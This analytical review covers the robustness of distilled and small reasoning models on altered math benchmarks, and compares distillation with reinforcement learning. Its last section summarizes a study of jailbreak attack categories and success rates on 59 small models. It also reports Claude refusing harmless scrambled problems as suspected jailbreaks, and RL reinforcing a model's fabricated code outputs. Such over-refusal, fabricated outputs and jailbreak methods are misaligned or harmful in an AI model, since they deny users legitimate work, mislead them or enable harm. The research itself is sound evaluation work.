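The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are almost certainly far larger, but they answered without a long reasoning trace, so the comparison is partly between answering with and without one. The 32-billion-parameter student beat OpenAI's o1-mini, which did reason at length, by 9 points on AIME, but the test has 30 questions, so the difference could be chance.

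These scores are now out of date, since the leading models of 2026 solve nearly every AIME problem. On the new contests of February 2025, the student models' scores did not clearly fall more than R1's, but those contests used ordinary prose and notation, like the problems the student models had trained on.

### AIME problems in scrambled text

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, kept the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025 and changed only the text. They wrote 13 rules, each of which a short program can reverse exactly:

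| Group | What the rules do |
|---|---|
| Substitutions (3) | put "not not" before numbers and adjectives; replace terms with their opposites; wrap terms in meaningless labels |
| Mixed problems (3) | alternate the problem with a second one, by line, word or character |
| Reversals (3) | reverse the order of the sentences, the order of the words, or the letters within each word |
| Grids (4) | write the text in a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, back and forth along rows, or down and up columns |

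The prompt explains the rule in plain English and tells the model to recover the original problem before solving it. The "not not" rule is the only one the prompt doesn't explain, because it is self-explanatory.

For example, the problem "ADD 12 TO 30", which is much easier than any in AIME, fits into three rows of four characters when dots replace the spaces. In the left grid, the text runs along the rows, changing direction with each row. In the right grid, it runs down the first column, up the second, and so on.

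```
Along rows      Along columns
ADD.            A2.0
T.21            D1T3
O.30            D.O.
```

Both versions decode to the same sum, which equals 42. The row version leaves "ADD" and "30" intact, but anyone who forgets to reverse the second row will read 21 instead of 12 and answer 51. In the column version, each word and number runs up or down a column, so none appears intact along the rows.

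Golikov and colleagues tested eight models, with 16 attempts per problem for each of the five open-weights models and 8 for each of the three closed ones. The table gives some of the results. The average falls in accuracy appear to be relative to each model's accuracy on the ordinary problems.

| Model | Average fall | Results on single changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 99% correct on the row grid and 65% on the column grid (AIME 2024) |
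| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | refused most prompts that involved rearranging characters |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 47% | 16% on the row grid and about 1% on the column grid (AIME 2024) |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% (54% in the abstract) | 0% on the rectangle |

All the models did fairly well on the substitutions. The open-weights models did badly on reversals and grids. Qwen3-30B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B both scored 0% on the zigzag and on problems mixed character by character.

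At least three of the five open-weights models are distilled. R1-Distill-Llama-70B is one of DeepSeek's original R1 students, and Nvidia trained its two OpenReasoning-Nemotron models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on solutions from a later version of R1. Another of the five is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has not described as distilled. The test did not include R1, so it can't show whether the students are more fragile than their teacher. The closed models are newer than R1's students and better at ordinary AIME problems, so the test does not compare models with equal benchmark scores.

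Golikov and colleagues attribute Claude's low score to refusals rather than failed reasoning. They suspect that safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as a jailbreak or hidden instructions. This is plausible because attackers do hide harmful requests in ciphers and ask models to decode them. A refusal is still a failure for a user with a harmless problem, but it is not evidence that the model cannot decode the text or do the mathematics.

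### Decoding and tokenization

A model has to do two things to solve a scrambled problem. If it recovers the text with probability $d$ and then solves the problem as often as it normally would, its accuracy is

$$A_{\text{altered}}=d\,A_{\text{original}}$$

The model then loses a share $1-d$ of its accuracy, however good it is at mathematics. A 47% loss could mean that the model decodes about half the problems and reasons as well as before on those. Golikov and colleagues measured accuracy and output length, neither of which shows at which stage a model failed.

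Tokenization makes decoding harder for a language model than for a person. A tokenizer cuts the text into common pieces, so "prime" may be a single token, and the model must have learned which letters each token contains. Scrambling letters produces rare fragments, and the model must work out their spelling, reorder the letters and recognize the words. Replacing a whole word leaves familiar tokens in place, which fits the good results on substitutions. But tokenization cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also read tokens and lost little.

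Small differences in copying skill can also produce very large differences in accuracy here. Suppose a model copies each character correctly with probability $c$, and a problem has 300 characters. The chance of a perfect copy is $c^{300}$, which is 74% if $c$ is 99.9% and 5% if $c$ is 99%. Real results should be less extreme because models can repair a misspelled word from context, though not a wrong digit. Even so, a student that is only slightly worse than a larger model at copying characters could fail nearly every problem.

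The limit on output length probably lowered some scores too. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle problems. Golikov and colleagues stopped every attempt at about 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. They describe these outputs as unproductive loops, so a higher limit might not have helped much.

Missing training data is another possible cause. The models distilled from R1 were trained on traces that begin with a readable problem, and their training may have included few examples of recovering one. Adding decoded examples to the training set would test this. A model that can run code could avoid the difficulty, because a few lines of Python undo any of the 13 rules.

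### Several problems in one prompt

Long outputs might also harm reasoning by filling the context, the text a model can draw on as it writes. To test this without any decoding, Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated, unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open-weights models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem when others came before it. The closed models declined less, but the researchers tested them only on prompts with one problem or four.

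They then looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it writes the next one. The weights for each new token add up to 1. If $A_{t,j}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to an earlier token $j$, the share that goes to a region $R$ of the text is

$$\mu_R(t)=\sum_{j\in R}A_{t,j}$$

While the Qwen3 and Nemotron models worked on the fourth problem, their middle and late layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the first three problems and their solutions. Golikov and colleagues conclude that old reasoning interferes with new reasoning, and they propose that models clear their working notes between steps.

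The fall in accuracy is better established than this explanation. If the four problems are similar in length, the first three make up at least three quarters of the material, so the models were already ignoring most of it. The measurements don't show that the remaining attention caused the errors. Models trained on one problem at a time may lack practice at starting a fourth after tens of thousands of tokens, and some attempts ran out of tokens. Size alone can't explain the decline, since it occurs in gpt-oss-120b as well as in much smaller models.

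### Errors planted in a partial solution

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) altered the reasoning instead of the question. They gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K problems and asked them to finish each one. They tested five types of change on 100 problems each and compared the results with those for the correct partial solutions.

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets three times as many from a friend, and then gives away half of the total. The correct total is 14 + 42 = 56, which leaves him with 28. The altered solution puts the total at 54, and GPT-4o-mini used that figure and answered 27. On a similar problem, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the planted error, corrected it and got the right answer.

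For each type of alteration, planted arithmetic errors and redundant steps, the table shows percent accuracy with the correct partial solution and then with the altered one.

| Model | Parameters | Arithmetic error | Redundant steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3B | 80 → 22 | 99 → 93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B | 95 → 39 | 95 → 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 96 → 61 | 89 → 89 |
| Ministral 8B | 8B | 98 → 69 | 96 → 99 |
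| Llama 4 Scout | 109B | 99 → 94 | 99 → 98 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235B | 99 → 96 | 100 → 100 |
| Mistral Large | 675B | 97 → 89 | 98 → 97 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685B | 98 → 92 | 100 → 100 |

To measure the effect of size, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal divided each model's accuracy on the altered problems by its accuracy on the originals and fitted a straight line against the logarithm of its parameter count. A tenfold increase in size raised this ratio by 0.194 for arithmetic errors, 0.065 for changed units, 0.031 for skipped steps, 0.026 for false claims attributed to the problem's author, and 0.006 for redundant steps.

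The sizes of the closed models are guesses, but the main result doesn't depend on them. For arithmetic errors, a line fitted to just the eight models in the table rises by 0.24 for each tenfold increase in size. But a straight line describes the trend poorly, because nearly all the improvement comes between 3 billion and about 100 billion parameters, and the two largest models do slightly worse than Llama 4 Scout.

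Ministral 8B and DeepSeek V3.2 both scored 98% when given the correct partial solution. With the planted error, Ministral 8B scored 69% and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 92%. This 23-point gap is over four times its standard error, so the small model matches the large one only when the steps it is given are correct. Even then, the tie may hide a difference in ability, because both scores are close to the maximum.

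The result for redundant steps may reflect the test's design more than model size. In the published example, the padded solution still contains the final answer, so a model only has to find and repeat it. The changed-unit results also warrant caution because some questions don't specify a unit, so a model that answers in seconds instead of minutes may still be correct.

### New numbers and irrelevant sentences

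In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) turned 248 school arithmetic problems into templates in nine languages and generated five new versions of each, with new names, new numbers or both. Some versions also include an irrelevant sentence. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18. With 20 eggs at $3 each, she would earn $39. Adding a sentence about apples from her uncle doesn't change either answer.

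The table gives accuracy in percent on the English questions. The models that can reason at length ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Model | Original | New names | New numbers | New names and numbers, irrelevant sentence | Total fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 85.5 | 85.6 | 68.1 | 61.3 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.7 | 92.8 | 76.9 | 76.5 | 16.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6 | 94.4 | 81.6 | 77.6 | 18.0 |
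| gpt-oss-20B | 95.6 | 94.9 | 88.9 | 78.8 | 16.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 96.4 | 96.2 | 93.5 | 90.6 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 95.2 | 93.4 | 68.9 | 64.4 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 94.7 | 81.5 | 79.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 98.4 | 97.2 | 93.8 | 88.9 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 92.7 | 89.5 | 8.9 |

Changing the numbers in a problem can lower scores sharply, while changing the names has little effect. Harder arithmetic is a better explanation for much of this pattern than memorized answers, which would also produce it. Contamination should lower scores on both this test and GSM1k, but Llama 3 70B lost 26.3 points here when only the numbers changed and just 1.4 points on GSM1k, whose writers matched the size of its answers to those in the original test.

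Xu and colleagues conclude that robustness does not depend directly on size, because the larger gpt-oss model lost less than the smaller one while larger Gemma 3 models lost more. Their figures don't support the claim about Gemma. Averaged over the nine languages, the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter models lost nearly the same number of points in the hardest condition (16.8, 16.9 and 17.0). As a share of their original scores, they lost 34%, 25% and 24%, so by that measure the larger models were more robust.

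The larger gpt-oss model leads the smaller one by 0.8 points on the original English questions and by 11.8 on the hardest versions. The lead on the originals may be small because both models score close to the maximum there. On the hardest versions, the larger model's odds of a correct answer are 2.6 times the smaller one's, and the same ratio would give it a lead of only 2.7 points on the originals. With 248 questions, the observed lead of 0.8 points is not clearly different from 2.7.

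The irrelevant sentence accounts for most of the smaller gpt-oss model's extra drop in score compared with the larger model. Adding it to questions with new names and numbers lowered the smaller model's score by 9.3 points and the larger one's by 1.4. The smaller model seems to have trouble ignoring irrelevant context, and the right prompt partly corrects this. On questions with new numbers and an irrelevant sentence, including eight worked examples in the prompt raised its score from 80.6% to 86.8%, while the larger model scored 92.1% without examples. Since the examples did not change the smaller model's parameters, size cannot account for the whole gap between the two models.

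Size also doesn't explain the differences between families. Llama 3 70B fell almost to the level of Gemma 3 4B. Qwen3.5 27B tied with DeepSeek V3, which has about 25 times as many parameters, on the original problems and finished within a point of it on the hardest versions. Qwen3.5 is a year newer, which probably helped, but the result shows that a small model can match a much larger one on both original and altered problems.

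Two Gemma 2 models allow a limited check on whether distillation makes a model more fragile. Google distilled the 9-billion-parameter model from a larger one and trained the 27-billion-parameter model without distillation. Over the nine languages, the distilled model lost 43% of its original accuracy in the hardest condition, and the other lost 45%. The distilled model was no more fragile by this measure, but it started from a lower score, and the two models differ in size.

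A model's skill in the language of the question also matters. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify DeepSeek V3's errors on questions with new numbers. It found misunderstandings of the language in 1.2% of the English answers and 62.0% of those in Twi, a language of Ghana. Arithmetic errors were about equally common, at 4.0% in English and 3.2% in Twi.

### One correct answer and consistent correctness

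A model can also fail on a question it is able to answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The paper compares how often a model answers correctly at least once in a family with how often it does so consistently, across repeated tries and variants.

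The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and all five got at least one correct answer in every family. They averaged 85.8% for consistent correctness, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Occasional errors can produce a gap of this size. A model that answers correctly 97% of the time, with errors occurring at random, gets four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time. A model with 90% accuracy does so 65.6% of the time. A 7-point difference between two models on single answers therefore becomes a 23-point difference on four in a row, even if neither model is unusually sensitive to changes in wording.

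The 18 models include the developers' most capable models and their faster, cheaper ones. The gap between answering correctly once and answering correctly consistently ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points, but that range alone doesn't show how much of the difference comes from size rather than age or training. The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The models distilled from R1 read only text, so they could not attempt the picture questions.

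## Distillation and reinforcement learning from the same base model

The tests with altered problems could not separate the effect of distillation from that of size. Researchers can separate the two by training two copies of the same base model, one on supplied solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, and testing both outside the training domain. The copies have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain a difference in their results.

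### How each method changes a model

Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces makes the teacher's text more probable. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes several of its own solutions to each problem, and a program checks only whether each final answer matches the correct one, not the steps that led to it. Training then makes the solutions with correct answers more probable and the others less probable.

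Suppose a model chooses approach $i$ to a problem with probability $q_i$, which it computes from a raw score. One small training step changes that score in proportion to

$$\text{fine-tuning: } t_i-q_i \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } q_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Here $t_i$ is how often the teacher uses approach $i$, $r_i$ is 1 if that approach gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $\bar r$ is the model's average success rate. The table gives the results for a teacher that always uses an approach the student rarely tries.

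| Student's approach | Probability | Change from fine-tuning | Change from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method, correct | 30% | −0.30 | +0.207 |
| Teacher's method, correct | 1% | +0.99 | +0.007 |
| Failed attempts | 69% | −0.69 | −0.214 |

Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model already does well, and it can't teach a method that never appears in the model's own outputs. Fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs can teach a new method, but it also suppresses correct methods that the teacher doesn't use.

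This difference corresponds to the two directions of KL divergence. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) prove that reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied outputs minimizes the reverse KL divergence from a hypothetical perfect teacher, which assigns equal probability to all correct answers and lower probability to incorrect ones. Fine-tuning on traces approximately minimizes the forward KL divergence from the real teacher.

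### Card games and street directions

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads text and pictures. In the paper's card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt explained the new rule. With a queen, a six and two fours, 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 is correct under the training rule. Under the new rule that sum is 26, and a correct answer is 12 × 4 ÷ (6 − 4).

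In a second task, the model followed directions through city streets. It was trained to turn by compass direction, then tested with commands such as "left" and "slightly right". Chu and colleagues also changed the images while keeping the same rules, replacing black cards with red ones and New York with cities around the world.

Both copies started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and received equal amounts of computation. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on the unfamiliar versions, except for navigation with new commands, where it gives the percentage of correct steps.

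| Unfamiliar version | Start | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as pictures, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation as text, new commands | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with pictures, new commands | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as pictures, new color | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with pictures, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

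Fine-tuning lowered every score and reinforcement learning raised every one, but some of the changes were small. On the 18-route test in new cities, the model completed one fewer route after fine-tuning and 11 more after reinforcement learning. Its text navigation score fell from 80.8% to 1.3% after fine-tuning, which is too large a drop for a loss of spatial skill to explain. The model probably kept answering by the old rule, as Chu and colleagues saw in another heavily fine-tuned copy.

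In-domain, fine-tuning did poorly only on the picture version of the card game. Chu and colleagues tried ten more settings for that version, and none raised success on the trained rule much above 30%.

The experiment tests distillation only indirectly, because the fine-tuning data were expert solutions rather than a teacher model's reasoning traces. The reinforcement-learning copy also trained with a checker that flagged wrong answers and allowed further attempts. With one attempt, it improved on the new card values by only 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 with ten attempts. However, adding mistakes and checker messages to the fine-tuning data did not prevent the loss.

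Reinforcement learning also needed some fine-tuning first. Without it, every run failed because the base model's output rambled and the scoring program could not extract an answer. Too much fine-tuning was harmful too, because reinforcement learning could not restore a copy of the model that had already overfitted.

### Mathematics training and other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared distillation with reinforcement learning by training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned from Qwen3-32B's traces, filtered to keep only those with correct answers, and the other learned by reinforcement learning. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made a similar comparison with two smaller base models, training both copies of each model on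 identical data.

The table gives average accuracy in percent. The general tests differ between the two papers. Huan and colleagues tested reading comprehension, instruction following, spotting invented facts and common sense about time, while Shi and colleagues used questions on science, health care and common sense.

| Base model | Training | Mathematics | Science, code and planning | General tests |
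|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | none | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| | teacher's traces | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| | reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 17.8 | – | 53.7 |
| | teacher's traces | 30.8 | – | 40.8 |
| | reinforcement learning | 34.9 | – | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 13.1 | – | 38.0 |
| | teacher's traces | 31.7 | – | 32.6 |
| | reinforcement learning | 41.2 | – | 47.8 |

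(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but 51.0 is the average of their four scores.)

Distillation improved all three models' mathematics scores and lowered their scores on general tests. The Qwen2.5-7B pair is the most informative because the two copies score almost the same on MATH-500, at 69.2% and 71.4%. With 500 problems, chance could easily produce that difference. On the general tests they are 14.8 points apart, so the two copies, which are the same size, match on the mathematics benchmark but not in robustness. Without CommonsenseQA, where the distilled copy fell from 77.6% to 30.1%, the gap is 7.0 points.

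Problems with answer format probably exaggerate the measured loss in the 14-billion-parameter model. The distilled copy scored 2.3% at telling factual statements from invented ones, where guessing should score about 50%. Such a low score suggests the scoring program often failed to find a usable answer in the model's output.

Huan and colleagues also compared over 20 released models using a transferability index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics:

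$$\text{TI}=100\times\frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}},\qquad \Delta R=\text{average of }\frac{\text{new score}-\text{base score}}{\text{base score}}$$

On the general tests, the researchers' own distilled copy has an index of −41, and their reinforcement-learning copy has +29. Reading comprehension inflates the +29 because it started low, rising from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%. Without that test, the indices are about −37 and +5. These results are stronger evidence that reinforcement learning preserved general skills than that it improved them.

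All nine of the released fine-tuned models listed have a negative index on general tests, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning have a positive one. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scored −6.8, almost the same as the fine-tuned LIMO-32B at −6.7. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student lost very little, with an index of −3.1, possibly because its training set also covered writing and factual questions.

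### What changes inside the model

Huan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning moves a model further from its starting point than the task requires. They measured the KL divergence between trained and base models. For a copy fine-tuned on the teacher's answers without long reasoning, it was 0.372 on mathematics problems and 0.283 on instruction-following prompts, compared with 0.084 and 0.019 for the reinforcement-learning copy. When asked for a resignation email, the copy trained on long traces produced 158 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", while the reinforcement-learning copy produced 14.

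The measure of movement in the model's internal activations is less convincing, because total movement doesn't determine how much the model forgets. On general tests, the measure was 38.2 for the copy trained on long traces, which scored 21.1%, and 36.9 for the reinforcement-learning copy, which scored 53.2%.

Shi and colleagues looked for specific changes instead. They trained a sparse crosscoder, a network that translates the activations of several models into one shared list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. Each feature has a separate output vector $W$ for each model, and comparing the vectors' sizes shows which model uses the feature more:

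$$\frac{\lVert W_{\text{trained}}\rVert_1}{\lVert W_{\text{base}}\rVert_1+\lVert W_{\text{trained}}\rVert_1}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means the feature is specific to the trained model. Most features were shared after either kind of training. Fine-tuning quickly added many specialized features that then stayed fixed, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

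The researchers then took questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning copy got right, and found a small set of features that were more active in that copy on every task. Switching these features off made the reinforcement-learning copy significantly worse, and amplifying them in the base model improved it. This is good evidence that the features help produce the gains from reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about why distillation causes losses, because the researchers selected the features using questions where reinforcement learning had succeeded.

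### When reasoning steps recombine

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the losses more directly. Its theory divides reasoning into skills, such as substituting one expression into another, and routing, which determines which earlier result a skill uses next. If training shows one standard solution per problem, each skill always appears with the same routing. A student model can then reproduce every solution without learning that skills and routing are separable, and it may fail on a problem that combines them differently.

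Reinforcement learning can separate them because the model's own attempts vary. Let $p_0$ be the share of attempts that contain a particular step, and $\Delta$ the difference in success rate between attempts with it and attempts without it. Among successful attempts, the step's share rises by

$$\frac{p_0(1-p_0)\,\Delta}{\Pr(\text{success})}$$

If a step occurs in 10% of attempts, and attempts succeed 60% of the time with it and 20% without it, the step appears in 25% of successful attempts. If the model never tries the step, that share stays at zero. Fine-tuning therefore has to supply the steps before reinforcement learning can recombine them. In Kong and colleagues' experiments with artificial text-editing tasks, the best results on new combinations came from fine-tuning that covered every basic step, followed by reinforcement learning on combinations the fine-tuning had left out.

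The theory implies that more varied solutions should make distillation less brittle, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Javaheri and colleagues found that a 0.5-billion-parameter student scored slightly lower with three or eight sampled traces per problem than with one, although they tested only familiar kinds of mathematics.

### Conflicting results in mathematics

Researchers disagree about which method is better within the training domain. According to *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), distillation can beat reinforcement learning at reasoning in relatively small models, though the resulting models may generalize less well. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that distillation did better with a 950-million-parameter model from Meta. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did better in nearly every model they trained. Their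 table gives average scores on three mathematics tests, in percent. They lacked the resources to run reinforcement learning on the larger distilled models.

| Base model | Untrained | Distilled | Reinforcement learning | Distilled, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
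| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |

The amount of training explains much of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues distilled from 6.2 million samples and used each one four times. Their reinforcement learning ran for 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight attempts at each, so the model learned from 25,600 attempts. The distilled copy saw nearly a thousand times as many texts. Javaheri and colleagues trained once on roughly 8,000 problems, with one trace for each.

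Zhao and colleagues also overstate distillation's lead over reinforcement learning on GSM8K. They report scores of 74.0% for distillation and 57.0% for reinforcement learning, but their full results list 74.0% as the distilled model's MATH-500 score and 67.5% as its GSM8K score. The lead is therefore 10.5 points, not 17. Their base model had already scored 61.6% on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt, which suggests that the reinforcement learning was too brief to add much.

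The choice of teacher favored reinforcement learning in the other experiment. Javaheri and colleagues usually used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher trained by reinforcement learning. They limited answers to 2,048 tokens. When they used Qwen3-14B to teach Qwen2.5-7B instead, the student's average fell from 80.1% to 54.4%. Qwen3 models write long traces, so the limit may have cut off many of the student's answers. It also rules out the kind of distillation that made R1's students successful.

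The starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code and then make up the code's output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this tendency because the made-up outputs were often right, while distillation removed it because the teacher's traces contained no code. The claim that reinforcement learning also gives better results at 32 billion parameters rests on comparisons of released models trained with different recipes. Two reinforcement-learning models scored 93.6% and 85.1%, compared with 91.4% for a distilled model.

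Whether distillation narrows a model's abilities in mathematics also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 40% of the time. The first is better on a single attempt, but given many attempts the second solves nearly everything. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped more than distillation on single attempts, but less when models had many attempts. Distillation widened the range of mathematics problems the student models could sometimes solve, even though similar training made other models worse outside mathematics.

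### A larger model or a longer answer

Reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times as long as plain answers, so the computation spent on them could train a larger model instead. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher, Qwen3-235B, answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. They trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes on either the traces or the plain answers. Both methods are distillation, and the experiment includes no reinforcement learning.

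Students trained on traces usually scored higher than students of the same size trained on plain answers. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces scored 55.4%, compared with 53.6% for a 14-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers. At equal computation, a larger student trained on plain answers was usually the better choice. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers needed a fifth of the training computation to match a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces. The main exception was open-ended tasks, where traces justified the extra computation for students of 7 billion parameters or more. Training on plain answers first and using traces for only the last quarter of the examples captured most of the gain.

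The choice also depends on whether the user is limited by memory or response time. A phone with little memory may only have room for the small model, and training on traces is then the way to improve it. A user who needs quick replies is better off with the larger model, because students trained on traces write answers 7 to 15 times as long.

### Dividing the gap between data and size

Boizard and colleagues also compared training on mathematics alone with training on a general collection of prompts. The teacher scored 84.4% on general open-ended tasks. The last column shows roughly how much of the gap between student and teacher on these tasks disappears when the student learns from general traces instead of mathematics traces.

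| Student | Plain mathematics answers | Mathematics traces | General traces | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 31.8 | 8.2 | 41.3 | 43% |
| 1.5B | 50.8 | 38.3 | 60.5 | 48% |
| 3B | 59.8 | 48.6 | 64.7 | 45% |
| 7B | 66.5 | 60.4 | 70.4 | 42% |
| 14B | 70.8 | 69.2 | 74.2 | 33% |

By this estimate, the choice of distillation data accounts for a third to a half of the gap on unfamiliar open-ended tasks, and at most a quarter of the gap on general multiple-choice questions. Size accounts for at most the rest, because the teacher is also newer and better trained. The share for data is uncertain too, since the general collection has over four times as many examples.

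Narrow data also harms small students more than large ones. Compared with plain answers to the same mathematics problems, traces lowered the smallest student's score by 23.6 points and the largest's by 1.6. The harm comes from combining long traces, a narrow subject and a small model. Boizard and colleagues attribute it to the trace format because plain answers did little harm, but general traces have the same format and raised the smallest student's score by 16.4 points over plain answers.

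The small loss at 14 billion parameters also casts doubt on the much larger loss that Huan and colleagues found at that size. Boizard and colleagues used language models as judges, which extracted the final answer and ignored the reasoning before it. Their tests included two of the four that Huan and colleagues used. The two studies used different models and data, but scoring could explain much of the difference in results.

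Zhao and colleagues' 950-million-parameter model scored 0% on a programming test after fine-tuning on mathematics traces. Adding programming traces raised that score to 10.9% and left its MATH score about the same, so missing data had caused at least part of the failure. But its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 43.1% to 40.4%, a trade-off they attribute to the limited capacity of small models.

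## Fifty-nine small models under jailbreak attack

A small model could also lose the ability to refuse harmful requests if its training data leaves out refusals. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested refusals in 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, including the smallest model DeepSeek distilled from R1. They added two larger models, Qwen3-14B and StableLM-2-12B, for comparison. Each model received 70 harmful requests, five in each of 14 categories such as fraud, malware and physical harm.

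The requests reached the models in 12 ways, one of which was simply to ask.

| Kind of attack | Methods | General idea |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | ask directly |
| Gradient search | 5 | use the model's own gradients to find text that makes a refusal less likely |
| Template | 3 | place the request inside a long prepared text |
| Rewriting | 2 | have another language model reword the request |
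| Conversation | 1 | approach the request over several turns |

A classifier then judged whether each answer gave harmful help. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of answers that did. With 70 requests, an ASR of 27.1% means 19 harmful answers, and its standard error is about 5 percentage points. The classifier agrees with human judges about 93% of the time.

Wang and colleagues summarize each model by its average rate over the 12 methods. A determined attacker would do better than the average by trying several methods and keeping whichever worked. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini averages 27.5%, but the most successful method reaches 58.6%.

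### Size, ability and the kind of attack

The average was above 40% for 36 of the 59 models (61%). Four of those 36 were below 40.6%, so a threshold of 41% would reduce the share to 54%. Even without a jailbreak, 22 models (37%) gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests.

Parameter count hardly predicts a model's average success rate. The rank correlation between them is +0.11, which could easily arise by chance. Within a family, though, larger models resist plain requests better. Two StableLM models with 1.6 billion parameters answered 75.7% and 61.4% of them, while the 12-billion-parameter version answered 18.6%. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters answered 35.7%, 24.3%, 22.9% and 20.0%. The Qwen3 averages over all the methods show no such trend, at 45.2%, 50.4%, 40.5% and 40.6%.

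Models with higher general ability, measured by MMLU score, answered fewer plain requests (correlation −0.71), but the multi-turn conversation worked on them more often (+0.54). Because these effects are opposite, an average over both kinds of attack can show little effect of ability even if ability strongly affects each one.

These correlations come from released models that differ in much besides size and ability, but a few pairs in the study are the same size and differ in training. One of the two versions of MiniCPM-2B had an extra stage of direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. That version averaged 60.5%, compared with 41.7% for the version without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too little about safety.

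### Models too weak to attack

For a jailbreak to succeed, the model has to follow the attack and write a relevant answer, and it also has to not refuse. If a model manages the former with probability $c$, and refuses with probability $r$ when it has understood, then

$$\text{ASR}=c\,(1-r)$$

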